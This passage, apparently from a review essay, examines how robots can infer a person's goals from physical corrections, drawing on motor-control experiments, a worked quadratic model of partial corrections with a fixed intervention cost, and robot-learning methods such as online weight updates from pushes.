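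Moving one hand when something pushes the other is better evidence of selective correction than a pattern of scatter alone. In the simulations by Berret and Jean, stiff joints produced a similar pattern of scatter without feedback, but stiffness can't make one hand move when something pushes the other. *How virtual and mechanical coupling impact bimanual tracking* (2022) also reports that most people following a moving target used a hand only when it affected the cursor, although nobody had told them how much each hand contributed to the cursor's movement.

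### Corrections the task did not require

*Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* (Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to be cautious about the opposite inference, that if someone corrects an error, it must have mattered to them. The researchers attached vibrators over the tendons of the biceps and triceps. Vibration makes a muscle seem longer than it is, so the nervous system misjudges the arm's position even though nothing has pushed the arm off course.

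Nine people each made 600 reaches towards a target that was either 1 cm wide or more than 30 cm wide. A sideways error would make the hand miss the narrow target but not the wide one. In some trials, the researchers vibrated the biceps or triceps while a robotic handle kept the hand on a straight path, and measured how hard people pushed sideways against the handle. Vibrating the biceps mainly affected reaches away from the body, where the average force was 3.6 newtons for the narrow target and 2.3 for the wide one. Vibrating the triceps mainly affected reaches towards the body, where the averages were 2.4 and 1.5 newtons. The difference between targets emerged about 100 milliseconds after the vibration began, which the researchers consider too early for a deliberate decision.

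People therefore corrected less when the error didn't matter, but roughly two-thirds of the response remained. Keyser and colleagues discuss two explanations. Part of the response may be a reflex too fast to depend on the task, or the correction may be useful because the hand has to stop at the target, including any sideways movement. They suggest asking people to reach through the target without stopping. If the need to stop explains the remaining response, the response to the wide target should shrink further.

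*Implicit motor adaptation patterns in a redundant motor task manipulating a stick* (Kobayashi and Nozaki, 2024) challenges the minimal intervention principle more directly. People held a virtual stick with both hands and touched targets with its right tip. For 20 people, the software gradually tilted the stick by up to 6 degrees during each reach, turning it around the tip so that the tip stayed on course. The tilt had no effect on success, and nobody noticed it. Yet people began to tilt the stick the other way, which partly cancelled the harmless tilt but sent the tip slightly off course.

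Kobayashi and Nozaki attribute this to people's habit of tilting the stick when they move its tip at an angle to the horizontal. Because of this habit, when people change the tilt, the direction of the tip tends to change too. In another of their experiments, the software rotated the path of the tip instead. People corrected that error and put up with a strange-looking tilt, much as the principle predicts.

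The stick experiments measure adaptation, which is how errors change later movements, rather than correction within a movement. *Task Instructions and the Need for Feedback Correction* (2023) describes an experiment in which 24 people either corrected for a push or, on instruction, let it carry their hand away. The instruction changed how visual feedback affected the movement under way, but not how that feedback affected adaptation. So a person may leave an error uncorrected and still adjust for it next time. Adaptation can also depend on the goal, however. When Diedrichsen had eight more people practise against a steady push on one hand, the other hand adapted too only if both hands controlled the same cursor.

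### Delaying or avoiding a correction

People may also leave an error alone because they expect to learn more before the error matters. In Onagawa and Kudo (2021), *Flexible planning of corrective responses for double-step reduction*, 14 people moved a cursor towards three possible targets, 24 cm away. In the main trials, one of the outer targets disappeared after 2 cm of movement and another target disappeared after 12 cm, leaving the final one. In comparison trials, people learned the final target after 2 cm.

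When two targets remained, people corrected their direction less than the researchers predicted by averaging their movements towards single targets. They could have aimed between the two targets, but waiting to correct made sense because the central target never disappeared at the first step. It was the right one half of the time, and then someone who kept heading for the centre needed no correction.

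The evidence that people were saving effort is weaker here than in the dumbbell experiment. Onagawa and Kudo expected people to correct more at the first step when the targets were further apart, because a late correction would take more effort, but they found no such effect. People may also have favoured the central target because it was the most likely at the start, and failed to update when one of the others disappeared. Either way, an observer who saw only the first half of the reach could wrongly take the lack of a correction as approval.

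People may also plan ahead to avoid corrections that take more effort. *Energy minimization within target-directed aiming* (2020) reports that people stop short of a target more when aiming down than when aiming up, presumably because they would have to correct a downward overshoot against gravity. This difference did not depend on the size or number of targets, although the researchers had expected it only for single movements to small targets.

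If a correction takes too much effort, a person might change their goal. *Continuous evaluation of cost-to-go for flexible reaching control and online decisions* (2023) simulates an experiment with three targets that offered different rewards. After a push, the simulated controller sometimes switched from the most rewarding target to one that took less effort to reach. Even a complete correction would then end at a goal the person would not have chosen without the push.

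### Correcting errors that affect someone else

In most of these experiments, people corrected errors that affected only themselves. *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions* (Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people shared a cursor midway between their hands. Each person had a narrow or wide target and could see their partner's. The researchers told each person that their success depended only on getting the cursor into their own target. In some trials, the cursor suddenly jumped 3 cm to one side.

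When both targets were wide, neither person steered the cursor back after it jumped. But when only their partner's target was narrow, people pushed against the jump, although they had nothing to gain. They did so within 180 to 230 milliseconds, before voluntary control usually begins. A second experiment, in which the targets jumped instead, gave the same result. Each experiment involved 48 people. Of the four models that Sullivan and colleagues compared, the best match was one in which people anticipated their partner's actions and gave the partner's costs half the weight of their own.

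People with narrow targets responded less to the cursor jump if their partner's target was also narrow, as though they expected help. When the targets jumped instead, this difference appeared only in slightly later responses. Supervisors who trust a robot to recover may similarly correct it less.

But these people already had their hands on the controls, and they could see what their partner was trying to do. None of these experiments measured the fixed effort of stepping in to correct a machine.

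## A worked model of a correction that stops short

The laboratory experiments show that people often stop short of a goal, but not how what they correct would change if stepping in always took a fixed amount of effort. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this.

A robot is at position r on a line, and its supervisor wants it at g. The supervisor can leave it alone or move it once, to any position x. Their loss from the error is (w/2)(g − x)², where w is how much they care about the error. Moving the robot adds a loss of (λ/2)(x − r)², where λ is how much they mind the effort. Any move, however short, also adds k.

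### Where the person stops

Once the person has stepped in, k no longer affects their choice. Moving the robot slightly further reduces the error cost at a rate of w(g − x) and increases the moving cost at a rate of λ(x − r). The person stops where these rates are equal, at

x = (wg + λr) / (w + λ)

The correction ends at a weighted average of the goal and the starting point. It leaves a fraction λ / (w + λ) of the original error uncorrected.

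Suppose r = 0, g = 4, w = 3, λ = 1 and k = 2. The person moves the robot to 3 and stops. This costs them 8 in total: 1.5 for the remaining error, 4.5 for moving and 2 for stepping in. Going all the way to 4 would cost 10, and doing nothing would cost 24. They would still rather have the robot at 4, but not enough to push it the rest of the way.

### When the person steps in

Stepping in reduces the combined cost of error and effort by w²(g − r)² / 2(w + λ). The person acts only if this saving exceeds k, so only if

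|g − r| > √(2k(w + λ)) / w

With the same numbers, the threshold is 1.33. If the robot starts 1.3 units from the goal, the person leaves it there, but if it starts 1.4 units away, they correct it to 0.35 units away. The robot can therefore end up farther from the goal after a small mistake than after a larger one.

The threshold depends strongly on how much the person cares. In the table, λ is fixed at 1, k at 2 and the distance to the goal at 4 units.

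| How much the error matters (w) | Largest error the person ignores | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.90 | 0 (no correction) |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 3.64 |

At w = 0.5, the person ignores errors of up to 4.9 units. Unless the robot is very far off, they behave exactly like someone who doesn't care at all, so the lack of a correction is weak evidence about anything that matters only a little to them.

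The threshold also depends on what the person thinks the robot will learn. If they expect one correction to carry over to ten similar tasks, the error counts ten times, so w is in effect 5 instead of 0.5. They would then step in for any error above 0.98. Not correcting the robot is therefore stronger evidence of approval from someone who expects it to learn than from someone who expects to have to repeat the correction.

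The model must assume that the person moves the robot only once. Because the moving cost grows with the square of the distance, two short pushes take less effort than one long one. In the example, two equal pushes would take the robot to 3.43 at a total cost of 7.43, even with k counted twice. Splitting a real push into ever shorter ones probably doesn't keep reducing the effort, which is one reason not to take the quadratic form too seriously.

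### One fixed cost for several errors

A robot can be wrong in several ways at once. *Price Setting With Menu Cost for Multiproduct Firms* (Alvarez and Lippi, 2014) models a firm that pays a fixed "menu cost" once and can then change the prices of all its products. Much like that firm, a supervisor who has already taken hold of a robot arm to correct one error can correct the others in the same intervention.

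If one fixed cost k covers every dimension, the person compares it with the total saving. Suppose k = 2 and there are two errors of 1 unit, each with w = 3 and λ = 1. Reducing either error would save 1.125, which is too little to justify a correction alone. Together they save 2.25, so the person steps in and reduces both. An observer would be wrong to infer that one serious fault prompted the correction.

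Sharing the effort of stepping in across several corrections also changes what we can infer when a person leaves something alone. Suppose the coffee cup is 4 units too close to the laptop, with w = 3, and 4 units too high, with w = 0.5. If height were the only problem, the person would ignore it. But since they are already moving the cup sideways, they also lower it by 1.33 units. In this model, a person who has stepped in makes at least a slight correction to every error they notice and care about. If they push the cup sideways and leave its height unchanged, the height was right, they didn't care about it, or they didn't notice it.

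In practice, changing a second dimension probably takes a small fixed effort, since the person has to think about it. If that effort is 0.5, they ignore height errors of up to 2.45 units during a sideways push, compared with 4.9 when they have no other reason to step in. So an uncorrected error is better evidence of approval when the person was correcting something else at the time.

### From the stopping point back to the goal

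An observer who sees the robot start at r and end at x can rearrange the formula for the stopping point:

g = x + (λ/w)(x − r)

The observer knows x and r but not λ/w, so one correction cannot determine the goal. If the person moves the robot from 0 to 3, the goal is 4 if λ/w is 1/3, and 6 if λ/w is 1. The literal reading sets λ/w to zero and puts the goal at 3. If the person didn't overshoot, the correction does show that the goal is at 3 or beyond. Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data narrow down the answer without settling it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes the reward functions that developers infer from human feedback on AI systems as partially identified.

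If an observer guesses λ/w, the error in the inferred goal is the error in the guess multiplied by x − r. The inferred goal is therefore more accurate than the literal reading if the guess is above zero and below twice the true value. In the example, any guess between 0 and 2/3 puts the inferred goal less than 1 unit from its true position. A guess of 1 puts it 2 units too far, which is worse than taking the correction literally.

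Researchers disagree about whether small errors in a model of human behaviour cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree that this can happen if someone constructs the errors adversarially. But they also identify conditions they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In the quadratic model, the error in the inferred goal stays within this kind of limit, but the error in the inferred weight does not, as the measured slopes will show.

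### Several starting points

The observer can learn more by watching the same person correct the robot from different places. Written as a function of r, the stopping point is

x = wg / (w + λ) + r × λ / (w + λ)

so a plot of stopping points against starting points is a straight line with slope λ / (w + λ). From a start at 0, the person in the example stops at 3. From a start at 8, they bring the robot back to 5. The slope is (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25, which gives λ/w = 1/3. The formula for the goal then gives g = 4 from either correction.

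*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains in general terms why this works. Some reward functions fit the observed behaviour in one environment but predict different behaviour in another, so an observer who can choose the environments can eliminate this ambiguity with a few experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that two environments are typically enough. In the quadratic model, each starting point serves as a new environment.

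Another ambiguity always remains, because behaviour doesn't reveal how much someone cares in absolute terms. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it everywhere, never changes the best behaviour. Likewise, multiplying w, λ and k by ten changes nothing the person does. An observer can therefore learn only how much someone cares about an error compared with effort, which is enough for a robot to decide where to stop.

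The fixed cost also sets a minimum size for corrections, reached at the threshold. This minimum is √(2k / (w + λ)), or 1 unit in the example. An observer who sees many corrections, none shorter than 1 unit, can work out k relative to w and λ. With real people, random variation would blur this minimum, and accidental bumps to the arm would add smaller movements.

The accuracy of the slope estimate depends on the starting points. Suppose the stopping points vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one correction from each start, the standard error of the slope is about 0.09 if the starts are at 0 and 8, but 0.71 if they are at 0 and 1, which is too large to be useful. Starts within the threshold are misleading because the person would leave the robot where it was. An observer who saw only starts at 3 and 5 would measure a slope of 1 and conclude that the person didn't care where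 the robot went.

Having starts on both sides of the goal also helps. Suppose effort grows in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, at 3 per unit. With w = 3, the person stops 1 unit short from any distant start. From starts at 0 and 1 they stop at 3 both times, so the observer measures a slope of zero and wrongly takes 3 as the goal. From starts at 0 and 8 they stop at 3 and 5, and the midpoint, 4, is still the true goal. Equally distant starts on opposite sides give the right goal however effort depends on distance, as long as effort is the same in both directions.

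Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, deal with an observer who sees only part of a movement. They assume the movement minimises a weighted sum of known features, and build a matrix from the observed part. With f features and n state variables, a rank of f + n − 1 guarantees that the observer can recover the weights up to a common scale. Seeing more of the movement generally raises the rank or leaves it unchanged. A system that stays at equilibrium gives no information about the weights, much as a robot already at g gives none about λ/w.

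Their method includes an unknown for the part of the movement that the observer hasn't seen. In a simulation of 100 time steps, it recovered the weights after about 20 steps wherever the observation began. Earlier methods, which ignored the unseen part, needed about 25 steps if they began at the first step and about 60 if they began at the third, because most of the informative movement happened early. So an observer who watches only the end of a correction may miss the part that reveals most about the person's goal.

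### Applying the model to measured slopes

In the dumbbell experiment by Acerbi and colleagues, the slope was 0.03 when people were sure of the target and 0.16 when they were unsure. In the quadratic model, these slopes mean that λ/w was about six times larger when people were unsure.

The slopes have standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02. Within one standard error of the smaller slope, w/λ ranges from 24 to 49, so we know only roughly how much more people cared about accuracy than about effort. Yet after a shift of 1.5 cm, the inferred goal varies by only about 0.03 cm over the same range. When people correct almost all of a shift, an observer can infer their goal precisely but only roughly how much they care about reaching it.

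Squared error can't explain why the two slopes differ, because uncertainty alone doesn't change the best stopping point. But the quadratic model may still work as an approximation if w can change with the person's uncertainty. Near the best answer, any smooth error cost is roughly quadratic, and w is its curvature there. If the error cost follows the experiment's scoring formula, with width σ, and the person's uncertainty has standard deviation s, this curvature is proportional to

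1 / (σ² + s²)^(3/2)

If the scatter of people's answers roughly measures their uncertainty, w was about seven times smaller when they were unsure. If λ stayed constant, λ/w would then be about seven times larger, which is close to the measured difference. This is only a plausibility check, because the slopes are imprecise and scatter is a crude measure of uncertainty.

Either way, an observer who applied the λ/w from the uncertain trials to the clear ones would do worse than one who took the corrections literally, because that λ/w is far more than twice the true value for the clear trials. A supervisor's λ/w may similarly differ between tasks where they know exactly what they want and tasks where they have only a rough idea.

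### How much silence reveals

The threshold explains why a person might leave a fault alone, and Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should conclude when they do. Suppose 20% of a robot's runs contain a fault, and the person never steps in without one. If they correct 60% of faults, then 8% of all runs contain a fault that they leave alone, and 80% contain no fault. After silence, the chance of a fault is

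0.08 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 9.1%

If the person corrects 95% of faults, the chance that an uncorrected run has a fault is 0.01 / 0.81, or 1.2%. If they correct none, perhaps because they have left the room, it is still 20%. Under the literal reading, the chance is zero in all three cases. Unnecessary corrections make little difference. If the person also steps in on 10% of faultless runs, the 9.1% rises to 10%.

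The share of faults a person corrects depends on what they notice and what they think is worth correcting. Suppose fault sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 4 units, and the person has w = 3, λ = 1 and k = 2. Two-thirds of faults are then above the threshold of 1.33. If the person notices 90% of faults, they correct 60% of all faults, as in the first case.

Silence makes a large fault much less likely and a small one slightly more likely. Before the run, there was a 13.3% chance of a fault above the threshold and a 6.7% chance of one below it. After silence, these chances are 1.5% and 7.6%. The observer can be fairly confident that there is no large fault. The chance of a small fault rises because one of the alternatives, a large fault, has become less likely.

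Repeated silence can mislead an observer. Suppose the robot does the same thing five times and the person never steps in. An observer who assumes the person has an independent 60% chance of correcting a fault each time will conclude that the chance of a fault has fallen to about 0.3%. But the person will never correct a fault below the threshold, however often they see it. The true chance is about 7.7%, and more silence won't reduce it.

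Silence during a correction is better evidence. If correcting several dimensions takes no more effort than correcting one, a person who steps in to fix one fault will also correct any others they notice. With a 90% chance of noticing, the chance that an uncorrected dimension is faulty falls from 20% to 2.4%. This assumes the person notices other faults as reliably as before, which may not be true of someone busy steering a cup away from a laptop.

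### Goals and planning flaws

All these inferences assume that people choose well given their costs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn without this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward function was.

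Suppose a person moves the robot from every distant start r to 3 + r/4. They may want it at 4, dislike effort and choose well. Or they may not mind effort and want the robot exactly where they leave it after each start. This literal reading corresponds to the paper's pairing of a planner that always takes the best immediate action with a reward for whatever the person does. The person may also have no preference and move the robot from habit. Or they may have the opposite reward function to the one in the first explanation and always choose the option that is worst for them. Observing more starting points can't show which explanation is right, because all four predict the same behaviour from every start.

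When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, explanations such as habit are close to the simplest possible, because the program needs to contain little more than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite.

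They also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify each of the person's biases and how strong it is. They support this conjecture with examples, such as the different explanations that people in America and India give for the same behaviour. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or reasoning, and can't get these from observing behaviour alone. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The quadratic model makes several, including that people dislike effort and don't deliberately choose the worst option. Few people would doubt these when someone pushes coffee away from a laptop.

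More ordinary planning flaws are harder to dismiss. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) studied a model with almost the same costs as the quadratic model, but without a fixed cost. In their model, a person who stops short may be avoiding effort, or may expect the target to be closer than it is. In 100 simulated datasets, estimates were poor when both the effort cost and the expectation were unknown, and improved considerably once the researchers fixed either one at its true value.

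They found, as Niehues and colleagues did in a later reanalysis, that testing people at several levels of uncertainty can separate the influence of expectations from the effort of moving. When a person can't see the target clearly, their expectations affect their judgement more, but moving takes the same effort. In a simulation with 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility, the researchers could estimate both quantities well. With 90 trials at a single level, the estimates were less certain and harder to separate. The method works only if the effort is the same at both levels, and it can distinguish only between explanations included in the model.

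Knowing which flaw a person has can help. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming noisily rational choice impaired inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. Some kinds of irrationality even made goals easier to infer, if the observer knew about them. Supervisors may also improve with practice, which would change the slope while the observer is trying to measure it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption that people already choose well with assumptions about how they improve. They prove guarantees for some combinations of assumption and method, and show that guarantees are impossible for the others.

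### Measuring effort separately

The most useful measurement would vary effort while the goal stays the same. If engineers stiffened the robot arm so that λ rose from 1 to 2, the person in the example would stop at 2.4 instead of 3, and the slope would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. A person who stopped at 3 from habit, or because they misjudged where the goal was, would still stop at 3. Acerbi and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the same people face different scoring rules and effort requirements.

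Engineers could also pay people for accuracy in a practice task with a known goal. The payment would set w, the slope would then give λ, and the smallest correction would give k, all in units of money. These values would transfer to real supervision only if people had similar time and attention to spare, so it would be better to measure the values during the supervisor's normal work.

How long people take to respond may provide further evidence. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* treats the moment someone steps in as a sign of how much error they will tolerate. If an error is growing steadily, that moment gives a direct estimate of that tolerance, although a distracted person will also step in late. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) keeps the task's goal fixed and infers each person's effort from their choices and the dynamics of their responses. It cites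 earlier work in which response times made such estimates more reliable.

Another possibility is to find out what information the person used. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want her opponent, Bob, to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. She calls in both cases, so it helps to know whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. Similarly, a recording of a supervisor's gaze could show whether they ever looked at the height of the cup. If they didn't, we can't infer anything about the height they wanted from their leaving it alone.

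Even a perfect measurement of the force or time a correction took would not show how much the person minded making it. Someone who enjoys guiding the arm by hand may push it further than the goal requires, and a force sensor would record the extra push as effort too.

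## Robots that infer goals from physical corrections

Most robot arms that work beside people give way when someone pushes them, then return to their planned path. The standard method, impedance control, makes the arm behave as though a spring connected it to that path, so a push moves the arm without changing the plan. Losey and colleagues argued that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so the robot should treat the push as evidence about its goal. They presented parts of their method at conferences in 2017 and 2018, and several later methods build on it.

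### From a push to new weights

The method assumes that the person scores each moment of the task as

reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here θ · φ is the same weighted sum of features as before, u is the force of the push, and λ sets how much the person minds the effort. The person would most like the robot to behave well without being pushed.

The robot has to plan while θ is hidden, and it treats each push as an observation of θ. The noisily rational formula links the two by making a push more likely the better it serves the person's θ. An exact solution would take too long to compute while someone is holding the arm, so Losey and colleagues simplified the problem. The robot plans as if it will know θ at the next moment, so it never counts on human help. It keeps a single best guess of θ instead of a probability for every possible value, and it compares whole paths rather than single actions.

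To compare paths, the software bends the plan into a complete path that the person might have had in mind:

intended path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros at every other moment. A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly along the path, and μ sets how far a given force bends it. The software then assumes that

P(intended path) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(intended) − λ‖intended − planned‖²)

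where Φ adds up each feature along the path. Effort now appears as the distance between the two paths. After one more approximation, the robot's best guess follows a simple rule:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

If closeness to the table adds up to 4.0 along the planned path and 4.6 along the intended one, and the learning rate α is 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3. The robot then replans its whole path with the new weights, and repeats the process while the person keeps pushing. The same rule appears in coactive learning, in which people improve a system's suggestions.

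The simplifications did little harm in a simulated problem small enough to also compute a fuller solution, which kept probabilities for the possible values of θ. When the simulated person behaved as the method assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 with the simple rule and 0.55 with the fuller solution. In another simulation, the robot learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path where the person pushed needed more, because it corrected one stretch of the path at a time and learned nothing about laptops.

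Ten people then tried the method on a real arm with seven joints. Depending on the task, the arm carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above the table, or over a laptop. The researchers chose the goal, showed people the desired path, and asked them to correct the robot with as little contact as possible. Everyone did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. With the learning robot, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the task went better. Asked how well the robot understood them, they rated the learning robot 5.1 on a seven-point scale and the other 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one person said that a hard push seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

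This was an easy test of inference. Each task had only one unknown weight, the other robot could not learn at all, and the researchers had told people exactly what to care about. The study is good evidence that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them, but it provides little evidence of how well the robot would infer people's own goals.

### Why the effort term disappears

The final rule does not contain λ, so two pushes that bend the path equally change the weights equally, even if one took much more effort. Losey and colleagues explain that the effort penalty does not depend on θ, so it cannot affect which θ fits best. That is true of the penalty for the push the person actually made, but the formula also needs a normaliser, which sums the same expression over every path the person could have intended so that the probabilities add up to one. Effort changes that total by different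 amounts for different values of θ.

It disappears because of how they approximate the total. They use Laplace's method, which approximates an integral using a bell curve, normally centred on the integrand's highest point. They centre it on the planned path, where effort is zero, reasoning that this is the robot's estimate of the best path. But if the planned path had been the best one for the person, the person would have had no reason to push.

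A simple case shows what this leaves out. Suppose the features are just the coordinates of the path, so that Φ(ξ) = ξ and the reward grows steadily with movement in the preferred direction. No whole task is like this, because moving further would always be better, but over a short push many rewards are roughly linear. If d is the displacement from the planned path to the intended one, the exact normaliser gives

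log P = θ · d − λ‖d‖² − ‖θ‖² / 4λ + constant

The approximation loses the third term. With it, the best-fitting weights are those for which d − θ / 2λ = 0, so

θ = 2λd

Under the stopping rule from the worked model, if the person stops after 0.2 units and λ is 1, their weight on that direction is 0.4. If the arm is stiffer and λ is 5, the same displacement implies a weight of 2. A push that takes more effort is evidence of a stronger preference, but the published rule makes the same change in both cases.

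Losey and colleagues also assume that θ is probably near the robot's starting guess θ₀, with variance α. Including this in the exact calculation gives

θ = 2λ(θ₀ + αd) / (2λ + α)

When λ is much larger than α, this is almost exactly the published rule, θ₀ + αd. So the rule is accurate when pushing takes a lot of effort, but it changes the weight too much when pushing takes little. Suppose θ₀ is 0, α is 1 and the person again moves the arm by 0.2. The published rule sets the weight to 0.2, while the exact answer is 0.18 if λ is 5 and only 0.03 if λ is 0.1.

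If every push took the same effort per unit of movement, an engineer could correct most of the difference between the published rule and the exact calculation by adjusting the learning rate. But lifting a robot's arm may be harder than pushing it sideways. If lifting takes four times the effort and someone moves the cup equally far up and across, the exact calculation without a starting guess gives height four times as much weight as sideways position, while the published rule weights them equally. The published rule also leaves the weights unchanged when nobody pushes, whereas the exact calculation moves them towards zero.

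The drawback of the exact calculation is that it needs a value for λ. If that value is twice what it should be, the inferred preference will also be twice what it should be, at least when there is no starting guess to limit the error. The exact calculation is therefore an improvement only if engineers have some idea of how much people mind pushing the robot.

Making the arm easier to move might reduce the effort of correcting it, but people also learn from its resistance. Losey and colleagues replan each path from the start of the task instead of from the arm's current position, so the arm keeps pulling towards its planned path. Without that pull, people could not easily feel where the robot was heading or tell whether it needed another correction.

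### Filling in the rest of the path

When a person pushes a robot's arm, the push shows where one point of the path should go, and the software has to infer the rest. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) treats this as a choice of how to measure the distance between paths. The software looks for the path closest to the original that passes through the corrected point and has the same start and end. If it measures distance point by point, only the corrected point moves, which leaves a spike in the path. If it compares velocities, the correction tapers off evenly towards both ends. Zhang and Dragan also tried bell-shaped curves that spread the change over a wider or narrower stretch.

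Suppose a path has 11 evenly spaced points and someone lifts the middle one by 10 cm. Moving that point alone adds 10 cm to the total height along the path. If the lift tapers evenly to zero at the ends, the points on each side rise by 8, 6, 4 and 2 cm, and the total increases by 50 cm. At the same learning rate, the correction would then change the weight the robot gives to height by five times as much. Zhang and Dragan found that wider spreads needed lower learning rates.

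The simulations covered 25 random scenes for each combination of the number of object types and the number of objects per type. In simple scenes, spreading a correction widely helped the robot learn faster. In cluttered scenes, it could change the path's distance from objects unrelated to the correction, and the robot then learned about those objects too.

In the user study, 26 people taught a robot arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. They made up to five corrections with each of two methods, one that moved a single point on the path and one that tapered the change along it. Tapering produced better paths in one of the two test scenes and marginally better ones in the other. People also said the tapered paths were closer to what they had in mind. Some participants had to correct the point where the robot's path was furthest from the ideal, while others could choose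 which point to correct. Those who chose taught the robot better, which suggests that people are good at picking useful places to push.

All these methods assume that the intended path passes through the point where the person stopped pushing. If the effort of pushing made them stop three-quarters of the way to their goal, a tapered path will be about a quarter short along its whole length. Learning weights helps, because the robot replans and may go further than the person pushed it. But in Losey and colleagues' simulations, the person intervened only when the robot was more than a set distance from the preferred path. Learning could therefore end when the robot's behaviour was tolerable but not yet what the person wanted.

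### Changes nobody meant to make

Someone who pushes a robot's arm down to lower a cup may also tilt the cup. The basic rule changes the weights on both height and angle, so the person has to correct the robot again to undo the change to the angle weight. To reduce this unintended learning, Losey and colleagues tried a one-at-a-time version of the rule, which updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most.

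They simulated a person who wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 timesteps with the all-at-once rule, compared with 3.56 with the one-at-a-time rule. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules gave the same results.

Twelve people then used both rules on the real arm. In one task, only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other, its angle was wrong too. The researchers explained how each rule worked but did not tell participants how to teach the arm.

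When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule ended with weights closer to the true ones. It also made fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and people felt they had less to undo. When only the height was wrong, it changed the angle's weight less but learned the height's weight less accurately. One possible reason is that some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the rule ignored the lowering. Neither rule significantly reduced how hard or how long people pushed.

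The worked model suggests another problem with updating one weight at a time, because a person who steps in to fix a serious error will tend to fix smaller ones too. If they move the cup well away from the laptop and lower it slightly, the lowering may be deliberate, but the one-at-a-time rule discards it. Whether the rule helps depends on how often small changes are accidental. More pushes would help distinguish accidental changes from deliberate ones if accidents varied in direction, but the simulated person's accidents were usually in the same direction.

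### Pushes that make sense only together

Both rules treat each push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong when two robot arms carry a bag of groceries to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time. Their first push moves one arm towards the right place but squeezes or stretches the bag. Their second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. An observer who looks only at the first push may conclude that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

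Li and colleagues score the whole series of pushes. They add up the rewards of the paths that result from each push, giving less weight to earlier ones, and subtract the total effort:

score = Σ weight × reward after each push − γ × Σ‖push‖²

For each possible θ, the software compares this score with the best one the person could have achieved with the same number of pushes. A goal becomes less likely if it would have called for gentler or quite different pushes. The best possible score also includes effort, so effort still affects the estimate. For one push in the linear case, this method gives θ = 2γd, the same answer as the exact normaliser.

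Finding the best series of pushes is slow because the software must work out both when to push and how hard. It computes the best series in advance for a sample of possible goals and stores the results, so it can update its estimate while the person is still correcting the robots.

Nine people corrected a pair of real robot arms in five episodes each, and the software had to decide which of three reward functions they were following. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the corrections together, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each correction separately, which is about as often as guessing would be.

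Another 15 people corrected simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole series of corrections, probably because people could correct it almost completely. With two robots, the final path was much less informative. Li and colleagues did not test their treatment of effort separately, so the improvement may come entirely from considering the pushes together.

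### Pushes that no known goal explains

A robot can learn the right weights only if the right features are on its list. Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm away from their body, and the list includes distance from the table but not distance from people. The push also brings the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot learns to keep its arm low. Keeping a probability for every θ would not solve this, because no θ includes a weight for distance from people.

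Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use effort to detect such cases. Their software calculates u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

A person can push in k directions, where k is seven for an arm with seven joints. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower the arm, so it gives a high β̂. Pushing mostly sideways is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. Suppose the gentlest push has a squared force of 4. If the person's push has a squared force of 5, β̂ is 3.5, but if its squared force is 20, β̂ is only 0.22.

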